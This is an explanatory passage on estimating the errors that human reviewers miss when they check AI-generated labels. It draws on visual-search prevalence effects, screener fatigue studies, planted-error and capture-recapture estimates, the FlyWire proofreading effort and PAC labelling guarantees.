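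Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses were hasty responses. Someone who has answered "no target" a hundred times in a row may press the same key again just before noticing a target. Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for a tool among photographs of toys, birds, clothes and food, and gave half of the participants a key that reversed their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. The group with the key had missed 27% before corrections, so they had noticed most of those tools a moment too late.

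With the key, the miss rate was 4% when half of the pictures contained a tool and 10% when 2% did. The rise was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, who each saw 20 tools at the lowest prevalence, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A button for returning to the previous item is still a safeguard that is easy to add to a labelling tool. It should help most when reviewers decide quickly, as these people did, taking under three seconds on average.

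Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste would make them miss rare diseases. They cited a 2003 laboratory study of radiologists that found no significant prevalence effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) later tested the question in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. These six knew they were being tested and may have been more alert, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

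Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained screeners checked five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. They were better at finding weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

The rarity of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some players may never have learned what the rarest items looked like. A label reviewer could likewise miss an unusual kind of error, even in a batch with many common errors.

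### A stricter threshold

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they call something a target. Their underlying ability to tell targets from other objects did not change.

A stricter threshold can be a sensible response to rarity. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion of each label can be measured on a scale. Right labels average 0 and wrong ones average 3, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. To make the fewest mistakes overall, the reviewer should change a label only when suspicion exceeds

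t = 3/2 + ln((1 − e)/e) / 3

where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. If 20% are wrong, the threshold is 1.96, and the reviewer catches 85% of the errors while changing 2.5% of the right labels. If 1% are wrong, the threshold rises to 3.03. The same reviewer, with the same skill and attention, then catches only 49% of the errors but changes just 0.1% of the right labels. This is a poor bargain for a project in which a missed error costs much more than an unnecessary change.

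In some experiments, rarity has the opposite effect, and people widen their idea of a target as targets become rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts this with the usual result and examines whether feedback determines which happens. A reviewer who starts to "correct" borderline labels because clear errors have become scarce would keep the correction rate up while making some labels worse.

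### How far corrections can outrun errors

Fleck and Mitroff recorded false alarms as well as misses, so their results can be used in the equation for the correction rate, c = e·d + (1 − e)·f. Here, a picture with a tool stands for a wrong label. The detection rate d and overcorrection rate f come from the participants who could not reverse their answers.

| Suggestions that are wrong | Wrong ones changed | Right ones changed | Correction rate | Labels still wrong |
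|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 45% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 81% | 0.22% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

Between the first row and the last, the correction rate falls by a factor of more than 30, but the rate of errors left in the labels falls by a factor of only eight. A team that measured a 90% detection rate at the start and never checked it again would conclude from the last correction rate that about 0.16% of labels were still wrong, which is a quarter of the actual figure.

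The labels still get better in this example, because the drop in detection from 90% to 69% offsets only part of the improvement in the suggestions. The residual error would stop falling only if the share of errors that reviewers miss grew as fast as the errors became rarer.

### Time on task

Rarity and fatigue can each make a reviewer miss errors, even without the other. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it doesn't make errors more common.

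In the classic 1948 experiments on sustained attention, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report an occasional double step. They missed more of these as time went on. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, note that performance in such tasks often declines after about 15 minutes. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a double step is gone in a moment, whereas X-ray images and mammograms stay on the screen until the viewer moves on. Suggested labels usually stay on the screen too, so baggage screening is a closer comparison than Mackworth's task.

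European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested screeners in a 60-minute simulation and found no decline in performance, whether or not the screeners took breaks. In the 2023 study, 22 screeners at an international airport worked for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups' average detection rates were almost identical, at 85.5% and 85.7%, and the longer sessions reduced detection only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. But the first group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so screeners who have to continue for the full hour might do worse.

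An earlier airport study, by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez, found a clearer decline at a fast pace. According to Buser and colleagues, the detection rate of screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% at the start to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The rate remained stable at a slower pace.

The largest of these airport studies, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,482 screeners and 642,035 images with planted weapons. Detection declined slightly during sessions of up to 25 minutes, and fell faster when the workload was high. Working in a quiet room away from the passengers reduced misses by about 9%, but the differences between individual screeners were much larger than any of these effects.

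Medical image reading provides another null result. In England, two readers examine each screening mammogram. A 2016 trial by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues covered almost 1.2 million women. The second reader went through some batches in reverse order, so that the two readers would not both be tired when they reached the same images. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one. A typical batch contained only about 35 cases, which may be too few to tire anyone.

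Few studies have tracked how many errors people catch at different points in a labelling session. The airport results suggest monitoring reviewers' pace as well as their hours. Better suggestions let reviewers work faster, as Pizzorno did when correcting the parser's output, but screeners' detection declined when the pace was fast.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection let the airport studies measure detection. The system selects passengers' bags at random and adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the screener's display. It reveals that the threat was fictional if the screener flags the bag, and reports a miss if the screener clears it. In the four-month study, about one image in 46 contained a planted threat.

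Airports use the system to measure and train screeners, and to make threats less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students looked for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. In one experiment, 30 of 150 ordinary screens contained a target, and the researchers added 50 screens with planted targets, which raised the share with a target from 20% to 40%. Detection on the ordinary screens rose from 68.7% to 74.4%.

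The benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers planted it. Detection of the letter they planted most often rose by eight points. Detection of the other letter, a fifth of the planted targets, rose by three points, which could be chance. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two letters, and detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the difference.

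Other attempts to counter the prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which neither forcing people to respond more slowly nor having two people search together helped. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback did help, but also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, although their letters were simple enough that false alarms were rare anyway. For mammograms, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having a second person check.

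### Estimating the errors nobody caught

A labelling project can plant errors too. Suppose the shop plants 50 wrong labels in a batch of 1,000 messages. The employee catches 30 of them and also corrects 60 real errors. The detection rate is about 30/50, or 60%. If the employee caught the same share of real errors, the batch contained about 60/0.6 = 100 real errors, and about 40 remain.

In general, if a reviewer catches *s* of *S* planted errors and corrects *R* real ones, then

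real errors remaining ≈ R · (S − s) / s

Someone has to check the corrections first, because *R* should not include right labels that the reviewer changed.

With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 46% to 72%, so the number of real errors remaining could be from 23 to 70. Planting 200 errors would narrow the range for remaining errors to between 30 and 53, but the planted errors would outnumber the real ones by two to one.

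The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the employee catches 60% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, 90 errors remain instead of 40. Errors that reviewers caught in the past would be too easy to spot, and errors that survived an earlier review would be too hard. A fairer method is to have experts label a random sample of the model's suggestions blind before the ordinary review and plant the errors they find, because these include mistakes of every difficulty. Each important type of error needs its own estimate, since detection varied greatly by type in the emissions-table experiment.

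Reviewers must also be unable to recognise the planted errors. A planted label might stand out, for example, if the model's written explanation beside it still supports the original one. Suppose the employee recognises ten of the 50 planted errors and catches half of the other 40. The employee still finds 30 planted errors, but the detection rate for real errors is 50%, so 60 real errors remain.

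Finally, planting errors must not change how reviewers work. If a batch of 1,000 contains ten real errors, adding 50 makes errors six times as common. If this makes the employee catch more errors of every kind, the estimate will still be right for that batch but too optimistic for batches without planted errors. If, as in Becker's experiments, the employee gets better mainly at finding the kind the shop planted, the estimate will be too optimistic for the seeded batch as well.

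The shop can reduce this problem by planting five errors in each of ten batches instead of 50 in one, much as Evans and colleagues spread their test cases over nine months. To measure ordinary performance, the shop should withhold the results from employees until the test is over. If it wants to keep them alert, it should plant more errors and report each miss immediately, but it can't then treat the detection rate as typical of ordinary review.

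### Bugs planted in code

In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors to train a critic, a language model that points out problems in code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then wrote up each bug as if they had just found it. Because the researchers knew where these bugs were, they could check whether the critic had found them.

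The researchers also tested the critic on code with naturally occurring errors, where people preferred its reviews to human-written ones 63% of the time. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs.

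The later Google DeepMind experiments were less encouraging for such teams, because seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people worse at catching its mistakes.

### A test for fatigue

The shop can use planted errors to find out whether its employees catch fewer mistakes late in a session:

1. It shuffles the messages and uses the same model throughout the session.
2. It prepares planted errors in pairs of the same type and similar difficulty. A coin toss decides which one appears in the first hour and which in the last.
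3. It shows some wrong labels twice, on different days, once early in a session and once late. Half of them appear late the first time, so that remembering a message doesn't favour either position.

Suppose the shop plants ten pairs in each of 20 sessions, and employees catch 140 of the 200 early errors and 110 of the 200 late ones. Detection has fallen from 70% to 55%, a drop of 15 points, with a margin of error of about nine points. With only one session, the margin would be more than 40 points, too wide to be useful.

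A fall in the correction rate during a shuffled session is weaker evidence, because employees may just be changing fewer correct labels. In the four-month airport study, screeners sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, even at workloads where they still found as many planted threats. The shop can check for this by including some labels it knows are correct and comparing how often employees change them early and late in the session. The airport systems did not record how often screeners sent harmless bags for a search, so neither airport study could calculate a false alarm rate.

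The repeated labels help to separate fatigue from other causes. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite research on simple letter searches in which missing a target once hardly affected the chance of missing it again in the same picture. If employees' misses were random lapses like these, about as many labels would be caught only early as only late. Suppose that 100 repeated labels give these results instead:

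| | Caught late | Missed late |
|---|---|---|
| Caught early | 45 | 25 |
| Missed early | 10 | 20 |

Employees caught 25 labels only when they appeared early and ten only when they appeared late. The same labels appeared in both positions, so the difference points to fatigue. Employees missed 20 labels both times, but would have missed only 13 or 14 if lapses at these rates were independent. They probably don't know how to judge some of these 20, and a break won't help with those.

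To measure the effect of rarity, the shop can randomly vary the number of planted errors between sessions and compare the share that employees catch in the first hour, before they have had much time to tire. If that share is smaller in sessions with fewer planted errors, shorter shifts won't solve the problem.

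## Checking with a second reviewer: the fly brain map

Planted errors show how many mistakes a reviewer catches, but someone has to make them first. A second reviewer can provide a similar test with real errors, because the errors one person finds show how many the other missed. FlyWire mapped the neurons in a fruit fly's brain and checked the map's accuracy with a second round of review. The two versions agreed 99.2% by volume, yet the map lacks more than half of the brain's connections.

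### Three million corrections

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) is based on electron microscope images of one female fly's brain. A neural network traced the neurons through the images. It sometimes split one neuron into several pieces or merged parts of different cells, and people corrected these mistakes by hand.

Research groups first corrected the neurons they were studying. Professional teams run from Princeton and Cambridge later corrected most of the rest, with help from volunteers, some of whom came from an online game about tracing neurons. The professionals practised on an average of more than 200 cells each before they could edit the real map.

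The published version of the map took 3,013,513 edits. The project estimated from a sample of timed tasks that an edit took 79 seconds on average, which adds up to about 33 years of full-time work. The map contains 139,255 neurons, so each neuron took about 22 edits and half an hour on average.

Proofreaders marked a neuron "complete" when it was ready for analysis, but anyone could still edit it. If it then changed substantially and nobody marked it complete again, the software flagged it for review. The professional teams worked through the pieces in a fixed order:

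1. every piece in the central brain with a detected cell nucleus;
2. the remaining pieces, from the most synapses (connection points between neurons) down to a cut-off of 100;
3. smaller pieces that shared at least 15 synapses with a single partner.

This stopping rule depends on how much a piece matters to the wiring, not on how many errors remain. Most pieces below the cut-offs stayed as the AI had left them.

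### A second look at 826 neurons

To measure accuracy, expert proofreaders rechecked 826 randomly chosen neurons from the central brain. The project mixed these with 3,106 pieces chosen because they looked doubtful, for example because they had changed since someone marked them complete. The experts didn't know which were which, and only the random neurons counted towards the accuracy estimate.

The project compared each neuron's volume before and after this review. Precision is the share of the original volume that the experts kept, and recall is the share of the final volume that was already there. The F1 score combines the two:

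F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 was 99.2%. Choosing the neurons at random and hiding which ones counted toward the score were good precautions. But the experts edited the existing reconstruction instead of tracing each neuron from scratch, so the score measures how little they changed. Like a low correction rate, it could mean that few errors remained or that the experts overlooked them. The score also covers only the central brain, while most of the fly's neurons are in the optic lobes, which process vision.

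### High agreement with most inputs missing

A fly neuron has a thick backbone and many thin twigs. The twigs take up little space but hold most of the sites where the neuron receives signals. Proofreaders concentrated on the backbones and added a twig only if they came across it or someone wanted it for a particular study.

Software had detected about 130 million synapses. The sending side belonged to a proofread neuron in 93.7% of them, but the receiving side did in only 44.7%. Both sides belonged to proofread neurons in 54.5 million synapses, or 42%.

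An example shows how this can happen even with a score of 99.2%. Suppose twigs make up 2% of a neuron's volume and receive 60% of its incoming signals. A reconstruction that lacks half the twigs still has 99% of the volume. If a second reviewer adds all the missing twigs, the F1 score is 99.5%, even though the original lacked 30% of the inputs. If the second reviewer also concentrates on the backbone and adds no twigs, the score is 100%.

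Whether the missing twigs matter depends on how the map is used. Dorkenwald and colleagues consider the map good enough to detect nearly all connections with more than nine synapses. If each synapse had a 42% chance of being in the map, independently of the others, a connection with ten synapses would be missed entirely only 0.4% of the time. But on average, only about four of its synapses would be in the map, and the paper's analyses count a connection only if it has at least five. Dorkenwald and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount connections.

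Raising the receiving-side figure from 44.7% to 50% would require proofreading more than 700,000 more fragments. If each needed one edit of average length, that would take nearly eight more years of work. People stopped adding the remaining twigs because each correction gained too little, even though millions of corrections remained. The project therefore looks to better images and software to add them.

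### Later corrections and a second fly

*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes an earlier public release of the map, with 127,978 neurons and optic lobes about 80% complete. The next release completed the optic lobes and added 11,277 neurons, mostly light-sensing cells. The map is still open to edits.

A more independent check came from the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, made with a different kind of microscope and different tracing software. Where the two maps overlap, the numbers of each cell type and the strong connections largely agree. This is better evidence than a second pass over the same tracing, because the two maps did not start from the same AI suggestions. However, both maps lack many twigs, so their agreement can't show that the weaker connections are complete.

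*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) added a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which has 166,691 neurons and took an estimated 44 years of proofreading. After comparing the maps, the researchers revised the cell type of about 4% of FlyWire's neurons. These revisions concern classification, so they don't measure tracing errors.

Berg and colleagues gave three reasons for considering the male map finished. Proofreaders had checked every fragment with more than 100 connections, the number of neurons matched earlier maps, and 98.9% of the 141,780 detected neuron nuclei belonged to a proofread neuron. The last check is the most informative because the nuclei provide a separate list of neurons that should be in the map, so they can reveal a missing neuron, though not a twig missing from a neuron already in the map.

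The male map attaches 94% of sending sites and 42% of receiving sites to neurons, similar to FlyWire. Berg and colleagues recommend reporting the share of synapses with both sides attached, which is 40.1% in their map. This figure is more useful for tracing a circuit, because a synapse with only one known end doesn't show which two neurons it connects.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

FlyWire's second review can't show how many errors both rounds missed. The experts saw the neurons after the first round of corrections, so they couldn't find the errors that round had already fixed. If two people correct separate copies of the same uncorrected material, the overlap between the errors they each find can be used to estimate the total number of errors.

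The mathematician George Pólya set out the calculation for two proofreaders in 1976. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* notes that Edward Deming and Chandra Sekar had published the same estimate in 1949, and that demographers use it to count events such as births and deaths.

Let *E* be the unknown number of errors. The first reader catches each error with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, independently of each other. If they find *A* and *B* errors, of which *C* are the same, then

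A ≈ pE, B ≈ qE and C ≈ pqE

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels *p* and *q*:

A·B / C ≈ (pE · qE) / (pqE) = E

Suppose the first reader finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The first reader's 40 errors work like planted errors for the second reader, who caught 20 of them, or half. If the second reader also caught half of all errors, the estimated total is 60, which is 40 × 30 / 20. Together the readers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about ten remain.

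A direct formula for the number of missed errors is (A − C)(B − C)/C, which here gives 20 × 10 / 20 = 10. With counts this small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 27 missed errors. If the readers find none of the same errors, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

*Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) gives the first rigorous theorem for Pólya's approximation. In practice, the hard part is finding two reviewers whose misses are unrelated.

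FlyWire could have run this test on its 826 sampled neurons by giving a second team the AI's original tracing. At the project's average of half an hour per neuron, this would have taken about 400 hours. Neurons in the central brain are about three times as long as those in the optic lobes, but even if correcting the sample took three times as long, the 1,200 hours would have been less than 2% of the total effort. The test would still have missed errors that the AI's tracing led both teams to accept.

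### Errors that neither reviewer would notice

Suppose the text in the example also contains 40 errors that neither reader would notice, perhaps because both misunderstand the same rule. One reader still finds 40 errors and the other 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is now 100, so 50 errors remain instead of the estimated ten.

The overlap is misleading here. One reader caught 40 of the 100 errors and the other caught 30. If their misses were unrelated, they would have caught about 12 of the same errors, but they shared 20 because both could find only the easier ones. No one can tell that 20 is too many without already knowing the total number of errors.

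A shared AI suggestion creates the same problem because it can lead both reviewers to accept the same wrong label. Suppose the shop's model mislabels 100 of 1,000 messages, and 60 of the errors are obvious while 40 are plausible. Two employees review separate copies, and each catches 80% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the plausible ones.

| | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | All errors |
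|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Found by each employee | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Found by both | 38.4 | 0.4 | 38.8 |
| Missed by both | 2.4 | 32.4 | 34.8 |

The formula gives a total of 52 × 52 / 38.8, or about 70. The employees found 65 between them, so the shop would conclude that about five errors remain, when 35 do. Separate estimates for each kind of error would be right on average, but the employees would usually have no plausible errors in common, which would leave the estimate for plausible errors undefined.

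The estimate will instead be too high if one employee concentrates on billing and the other on returns, because they will have few finds in common.

The shop can reduce the errors both employees miss by having them label a random sample without seeing the model's suggestions. A third person then checks every label where either employee disagreed with the model, and the confirmed errors give *A*, *B* and *C*. The employees may still share a misunderstanding of the guidelines, so it helps to choose people with different training.

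FlyWire's images had been flipped left to right, so every proofreader worked from a mirror image of the brain. Correcting more splits and mergers could not have revealed this error. Several researchers noticed it because the neurons connecting to a brain structure that is normally asymmetric in fruit flies were on the wrong side.

### Chao's estimator as a stopping rule

The overlap method extends to more than two searchers. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide when to stop a document search. Its searchers are five computer methods. Four are different machine-learning models that rank the documents, and the fifth picks documents at random. One person judges each proposed document. If a second searcher later proposes the same document, the software reuses the person's answer and records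 that both searchers found it.

Let f₁ be the number of relevant documents that exactly one method has found, and f₂ the number that exactly two have found. Anne Chao's estimator, published in 1987, puts the number that no method has found at

f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2·f₂)

If most documents have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. The formula follows from assuming that the number of methods that find a document has a Poisson distribution with mean λ. With *N* relevant documents, the expected values are

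f₀ = N·e^−λ, f₁ = N·λ·e^−λ and f₂ = N·λ²·e^−λ / 2

Squaring f₁ and dividing by 2·f₂ cancels λ² and leaves N·e^−λ, which is f₀. If some documents are harder to find than others, the formula tends to underestimate f₀, so Chao's estimate is a lower bound.

Bron and colleagues give an example from a review of research on viruses in farm animals, with 2,481 documents. After 500 judgements, the search had found 92 relevant documents. Of these, 40 were found by only one method and 33 by exactly two. The estimated number still missing is therefore 40² / (2 × 33), or about 24, which makes a total of 116. The true total was 120, within the 95% interval of 103 to 145.

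A team can stop when the number found reaches 95% of the estimated total or, more cautiously, 95% of the interval's upper limit. Bron and colleagues simulated both rules on 94 collections, with 30 sets of starting documents for each. The table compares these rules with AutoStop, which samples documents with known probabilities and weights them accordingly, and with Cormack and Grossman's budget method, which has no adjustable recall target.

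| Stopping rule | Documents read | Average recall | Runs that reached 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, estimated total | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| Chao, upper limit | 40% | 95.9% | 70% |
| AutoStop, upper limit | 74% | 98.2% | 89% |
| Budget method | 35% | 97.0% | 76% |

The cautious version averaged just above its target but fell short in three runs out of ten. At this target, the simpler budget method required less reading and met the target more often, though it doesn't provide an estimate of how many relevant documents may be left.

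The difference between an estimate and a guarantee is clearer at a target of 70% recall. The cautious Chao rule reached that target in 64% of runs. Cormack and Grossman's target method, which waits until the search has found ten hidden documents, reached it in 97%, the rate its theory predicts. It also required reading more than twice as many documents, 38% compared with 17%.

Two features of the Chao rule probably explain many of its early stops. All four models use the same word counts, so a document with unusual vocabulary may rank low in all four. The rule also checks its estimate after every ten judgements, so it has many chances to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. The random picks help with the first problem, but they take up about a fifth of the search.

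Like the other stopping rules, this one can't account for relevant documents that the reader wrongly rejects, because the software passes the same wrong answer to every method that proposes them.

### When another pass is worth the cost

An estimate of the remaining errors doesn't settle whether looking for them is worthwhile. Ferguson and Hardwick (1989), in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, treat this as a trade-off between the cost of each pass and the cost of each error left in the text. Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* derives the basic rule, which is to stop as soon as

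expected finds in the next pass ≤ (cost of a pass) / (cost of a missed error)

This rule compares stopping now with making exactly one more pass. It is optimal if the expected number of finds never rises from one pass to the next. Otherwise, a next pass expected to find little might still be worth making to reach a better one after it.

Suppose the shop expects 100 errors in a batch, each pass catches 70% of the remaining errors, a pass costs $200, and a missed error costs $20. Another pass is worthwhile only if the shop expects it to find more than ten errors.

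| Passes made | Errors expected to remain | Expected finds in the next pass | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | $2,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 21 | $800 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.3 | $580 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | $654 |

The shop should stop after two passes. If the number of errors follows a Poisson distribution with a known average, the shop can choose the number of passes before starting, because the number of errors found in one pass doesn't help predict how many are left. A shop that is unsure of the average would learn from each count and could revise its plan.

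Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that such conclusions can be extremely misleading when some errors are harder to detect than others. Reviewers catch the easy errors first, as in the emissions-table example, so a shop that assumes equal difficulty underestimates how many remain. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are easy, with an 85% chance of detection in each pass, and 20 are hard, with a 10% chance. After two passes, 18 errors remain instead of nine, and 16 of them are hard.

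Even so, the shop would be right not to pay for a similar third pass, because it would find only about three errors, worth $63. A specialist who caught 80% of both kinds of error would find about 14, worth $288. Ferguson and Hardwick extended their model to errors with different detection probabilities and costs, but a shop can use that version only if it knows that the hard errors exist, and the first two passes found only about four of them.

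## Deciding which AI labels a person must check: PAC labelling

The proofreading rules depend on how many errors remain and how hard they are to find, and both are hard to estimate from a reviewer's corrections. PAC ("probably approximately correct") labelling does not require either estimate. An expert labels a random sample of items, and the AI's mistakes in that sample determine which of its other labels can be kept without checking. The project stops when an upper bound on the final error is low enough, regardless of the correction rate.

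### The guarantee

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, start with a fixed dataset, an AI model that has labelled all of it, and an expert who could label any item at a cost. The project chooses ε, the largest share of wrong labels it will tolerate, and α, the risk it will accept of exceeding that share. The method then guarantees

P(share of final labels that are wrong ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

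A label is wrong if it differs from the one the expert would give. The probability is over random draws of the sample, so if ε and α are both 5%, at most one draw in 20 would lead to a dataset with more than 5% wrong labels.

The model also has to give each label an uncertainty score, such as one minus its stated confidence. The guarantee holds even if these scores are useless, but the expert then has to label more items.

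### The algorithm

1. The expert labels a random sample, and the project notes which of the AI's labels in it are wrong.
2. Starting from the lowest uncertainty score, the project considers accepting every AI label with a score up to some threshold. It counts the wrong labels in the sample up to that threshold, divides by the size of the whole sample, and calculates an upper confidence bound.
3. At the first threshold where the bound exceeds ε, the project stops. AI labels with lower scores stand, and the expert labels everything else.

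The project divides by the whole sample because the expert will label the items above the threshold, which then count as right. The simplest bound uses the normal approximation. If *p* is the share from step 2 and *m* is the sample size, the bound for α = 5% is

p + 1.645 · √(p(1 − p)/m)

Suppose the shop has 10,000 customer messages and sets both ε and α to 5%. An employee labels 500 random messages without seeing the model's suggestions. The model gives uncertainty scores in steps of 0.1.

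| Uncertainty score up to | Messages in the sample | Wrong AI labels | Share of all 500 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 120 | 4 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 240 | 22 | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.4 | 280 | 34 | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 320 | 48 | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| 1.0 | 500 | 120 | 24.0% | 27.1% |

The method keeps AI labels with scores up to 0.2, because the bound at 0.2 is 4.3%. At 0.3 the estimate is still below 5%, but the bound is 5.9%, so employees label every message with a score of 0.3 or more. About 4,000 messages have scores up to 0.2, and employees already labelled about 200 of them for the sample. Employees therefore avoid labelling about 3,800 messages, and about 3% of the final labels are wrong.

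The correction rate would not show this. In the sample, 105 of the 300 messages with scores of 0.3 or more had wrong AI labels. If employees checked that group in random order, their correction rate would stay at about 35% throughout.

The sample doesn't have to be uniform. A project can sample doubtful items more often if it uses inverse-probability weighting.

### Why trying many thresholds is safe

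Trying one threshold after another is safe here, even though repeated testing can let an inadequate document search pass by luck. Raising the threshold can only add errors, so there is a single tipping point, the lowest threshold at which the true error exceeds ε.

The final dataset can break the guarantee only if the project accepts AI labels at the tipping point. This requires the bound there to be at most ε even though the true error is higher, which happens with probability at most α. A bound that is too low at an earlier threshold does no harm, because the true error there is still acceptable. Later thresholds matter only if the project has already passed the tipping point. The guarantee therefore depends on one bound being right and needs no correction for the number of thresholds.

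The project has to stop at the first failure. If the shop checked every threshold and chose the highest one with a bound below 5%, each threshold beyond the tipping point would add another chance that an unlucky sample would lead it to the wrong choice.

### When the sample contains no errors

If the sample contains no errors, *p* is zero and the normal formula gives a bound of zero, however small the sample. The rule of three gives 0.6% for 500 labels. The difference doesn't matter when the target error rate is 5%, but it does for strict targets. Suppose a project tolerates 0.2% errors and the true rate is 0.3%. A sample of 500 will contain no errors 22% of the time, and the project will then accept every AI label, although it meant to limit the risk of accepting too many errors to 5%.

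The normal bound can also be too low when the sample contains a few errors. With 500 labels and a 5% target, it accepts a threshold with up to 18 errors, while an exact binomial calculation accepts at most 16. If the true error rate is just above 5%, the chance of seeing 18 or fewer errors is nearly 9%.

Candès and colleagues also test a bound based on betting. Checking whether the error rate could be as high as *q* is like watching a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each label in the sample will be right, at odds that would be fair if *q* were the true rate. If the true rate is *q* or higher, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20 is good evidence that the true rate is below *q*.

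If the sample contains no errors, a gambler who stakes everything each time has 1/(1 − q)ⁿ dollars after *n* labels. This reaches $20 when *q* is about 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. But a single error would bankrupt this gambler, so in practice the gambler stakes less. Staking half each time doubles the bound for an error-free sample to about 6/*n*, or 1.2% for 500 labels.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its abstract describes the method as valid for samples of any size, which holds only with an exact or betting bound.

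Such bounds can require many expert reviews. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to compare ways of estimating the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. The normal approximation needed 1,481 expert reviews, and a standard bound that avoids the approximation needed 4,154. The paper's own method, ATLAS, typically needed 603. It uses a betting bound and sends experts more often to groups of records whose labels are in doubt. ATLAS estimates the error rate but doesn't determine which labels to accept.

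### Labels saved on text, images and proteins

Candès and colleagues tested PAC labelling on text, images and proteins. GPT-4o, a language model, labelled the political leaning of news articles and the stance of texts on climate change, and output a confidence level with each label. Image classifiers labelled photographs from ImageNet. AlphaFold predicted protein structures, and structures determined in the laboratory served as the expert labels.

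*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares PAC labelling with its own method, conformal labelling, which controls the share of errors among the accepted AI labels. The table covers the image model CLIP on ImageNet and the language model Qwen3-32B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Both methods had a 5% target. The last column and the share accepted are calculated from the paper's results, assuming that experts label everything else correctly.

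| Data and method | AI labels accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Wrong in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PAC labelling | 37% | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, conformal labelling | 16% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| MMLU, PAC labelling | 62% | 6.9% | 4.3% |
| MMLU, conformal labelling | 51% | 4.9% | 2.5% |

CLIP mislabelled 40% of the images. PAC labelling still met the 5% error target while accepting more than a third of CLIP's labels, because the error rate is calculated over the whole dataset, including the images that experts labelled. Among the accepted CLIP labels alone, nearly 13% were wrong. PAC labelling therefore suits a project that will use the whole dataset, but conformal labelling is a better fit if the AI-labelled part will be used by itself.

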